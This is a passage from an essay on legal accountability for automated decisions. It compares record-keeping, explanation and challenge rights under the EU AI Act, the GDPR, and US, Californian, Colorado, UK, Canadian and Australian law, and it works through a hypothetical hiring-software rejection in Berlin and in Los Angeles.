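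Australian law has changed less than one might expect from the findings of the Robodebt commission, which wanted a new legal framework for automated decisions, with plain-language explanations and algorithms open to independent experts. The main reform with a firm date comes from a 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act. From December 10, 2026, agencies and many businesses must state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions their software makes or substantially helps to make, and what kinds of personal information it uses. The privacy regulator can penalize those that don't. Such a policy would not have told a Robodebt victim how the program calculated the debt. To find that out, people still depend on older laws, which let them request written reasons for many federal decisions and see their own records, and which forbid agencies to destroy records without authority. Chaney's bill would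 add duties specific to automated decisions.

### The laws against the paper file

The table sets these laws against the five things in the welfare folder.

| Law | Trace made at the time | Stated reasons | Access for the person | People to question | Named person who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Logs, six months or more, from December 2027 | On request, but doubtful before then | None to the logs | None | Staff must oversee the system, but the person needn't learn who |
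| GDPR | No set record or period | Procedure and principles applied, on request | Own data, in one to three months | A human who reconsiders, in many cases | The organisation only |
| U.S. credit law | 25 months | Principal reasons, within 30 days | Credit report; lender's file in a lawsuit | In a lawsuit | The lender only |
| U.S. federal agencies | Depends on the records schedule | Brief grounds for a denial | By request, with exemptions | Seldom senior officials | Varies by agency |
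| California employers | Four years | None; from 2027, logic and outcome on request | Own data, in 45 to 90 days | In a lawsuit | The employer only |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Three years | Within 30 days | Own data, to correct it | A human reviewer | The company only |
| United Kingdom | No set record or period | Information about the decision | Own data | A human who reconsiders | The organisation only |
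| Canada, federal | Two years or more | With a refusal | Own data | A human decides, at the top two levels | A senior official, for the system |
| Australia, federal | Depends on the records authority | On request, for many decisions | Own data | Often, at a tribunal | Varies by statute |

The column for stated reasons is the fullest. Reasons are easy for an institution to provide, because it writes them itself. The last column is nearly empty because hardly any of these laws let the person affected cross-examine someone without filing a lawsuit, which a welfare recipient in New York could do in 1975.

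### Rejected in Berlin and in Los Angeles

Suppose the same hiring program rejects a woman in Berlin and a man in Los Angeles on December 4, 2026. Each applied for a bookkeeping job and scored 41 out of 100. Both employers are large private companies that reject everyone who scores below 60. No recruiter opened either application. Each applicant writes to the employer that day.

Under the GDPR, the employer has until January 4 to give the woman in Berlin a copy of her data, which should include the score, and an explanation of how the program reached it. If the program treated two years of parental leave as unemployment, she can contest the result and have a person review it. The employer may claim that a recruiter made the final decision, but the SCHUFA ruling suggests that this won't help the employer much if the recruiter simply followed the score. She will not get other candidates' applications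 and probably won't get the program's weights.

The employer can extend its deadline to March 4 if the request is complex, but German equality law gives her only until February 4 to make a discrimination claim in writing, so she may have to claim before she has seen anything. She then has three months to sue, and employers often delete rejected applications after about six months. If she can show facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. The Court of Justice held in *Meister* (2012) that an employer's refusal to give any information can count towards showing those facts. If the company has a works council, the elected body that represents employees, the council may know more about the program than she can find out. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that national laws already require employers to consult employee representatives, even if the AI Act's dates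 change.

Nobody has to tell the man in Los Angeles why he was rejected. Under California's privacy law, he can ask the company for the personal information it holds on him, and it must answer by January 18, or by March 4 with an extension. The answer should include his score, since the state's attorney general has treated a company's inferences about a person as personal information. The right to an explanation of the program's logic begins on January 1 and probably doesn't cover a rejection in December.

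But the employer must keep his application and the program's data until December 4, 2030, and he has three years to complain to the state's Civil Rights Department. If he then sues, his lawyer can demand the program's test results and question the recruiter and the vendor's engineers under oath. German civil procedure has nothing comparable. American applicants have also begun to pool their cases. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed Derek Mobley to pursue his age-discrimination suit against Workday, a supplier of hiring software, on behalf of other applicants over 40.

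The woman can therefore get a short explanation in weeks for the cost of postage, while the man might get the whole file in a few years if he finds a lawyer. Neither arrangement is obviously better for someone who just wants the job. A California employer already has to keep the data behind the score, so sending him a letter like hers would cost little.

### Cost, privacy and records that explain nothing

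Business groups have mainly objected to the cost. Technology companies warned that Colorado's 2024 act would drive firms out of the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, and the EU cited unexpectedly high compliance costs as a reason for its delay. The objection is fair for requirements that take effect before the standards that define them, but weaker for record-keeping. When Colorado's legislators cut the act back, they removed the assessments and programs but still required companies to keep records for three years, which suggests that the records were not the expensive part.

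Privacy is a harder problem, because the Berlin employer that deletes applications after six months is complying with data protection law. Most rejected applicants probably don't want an employer to keep their life histories until 2030. The AI Act's six-month minimum yields to data protection law for this reason. Six months is just enough for the woman, who has two months to claim and three more to sue, but too short for someone who learns a year later that the program had marked down every applicant with a career break. A split record like the one proposed for the car loan would protect her better than early deletion, but legislators would have to authorize it, since an employer that keeps the data without that authority takes a legal risk.

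The most serious complaint is that an organisation can satisfy these rules with records that explain nothing. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot observed in November 2026 that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not most of the other items in the car-loan table. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, makes a similar point about human oversight. Teams produce an organisation chart, which fits Power's description of a ritual of verification. The useful evidence is the reviewer's name, what they could decide and what happened when the system went wrong.

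A law can specify the purpose of a record without listing its contents. This matters because legislators can't list the right fields for every system, and a fixed list would soon be out of date. The European consumer organisation BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) takes this approach to Article 86, arguing that an explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. The same test would work for logs. A regulator could pick twenty refusals at random and ask the employer to reconstruct each decision, which an employer that had kept only inputs and outputs would be unable to do.
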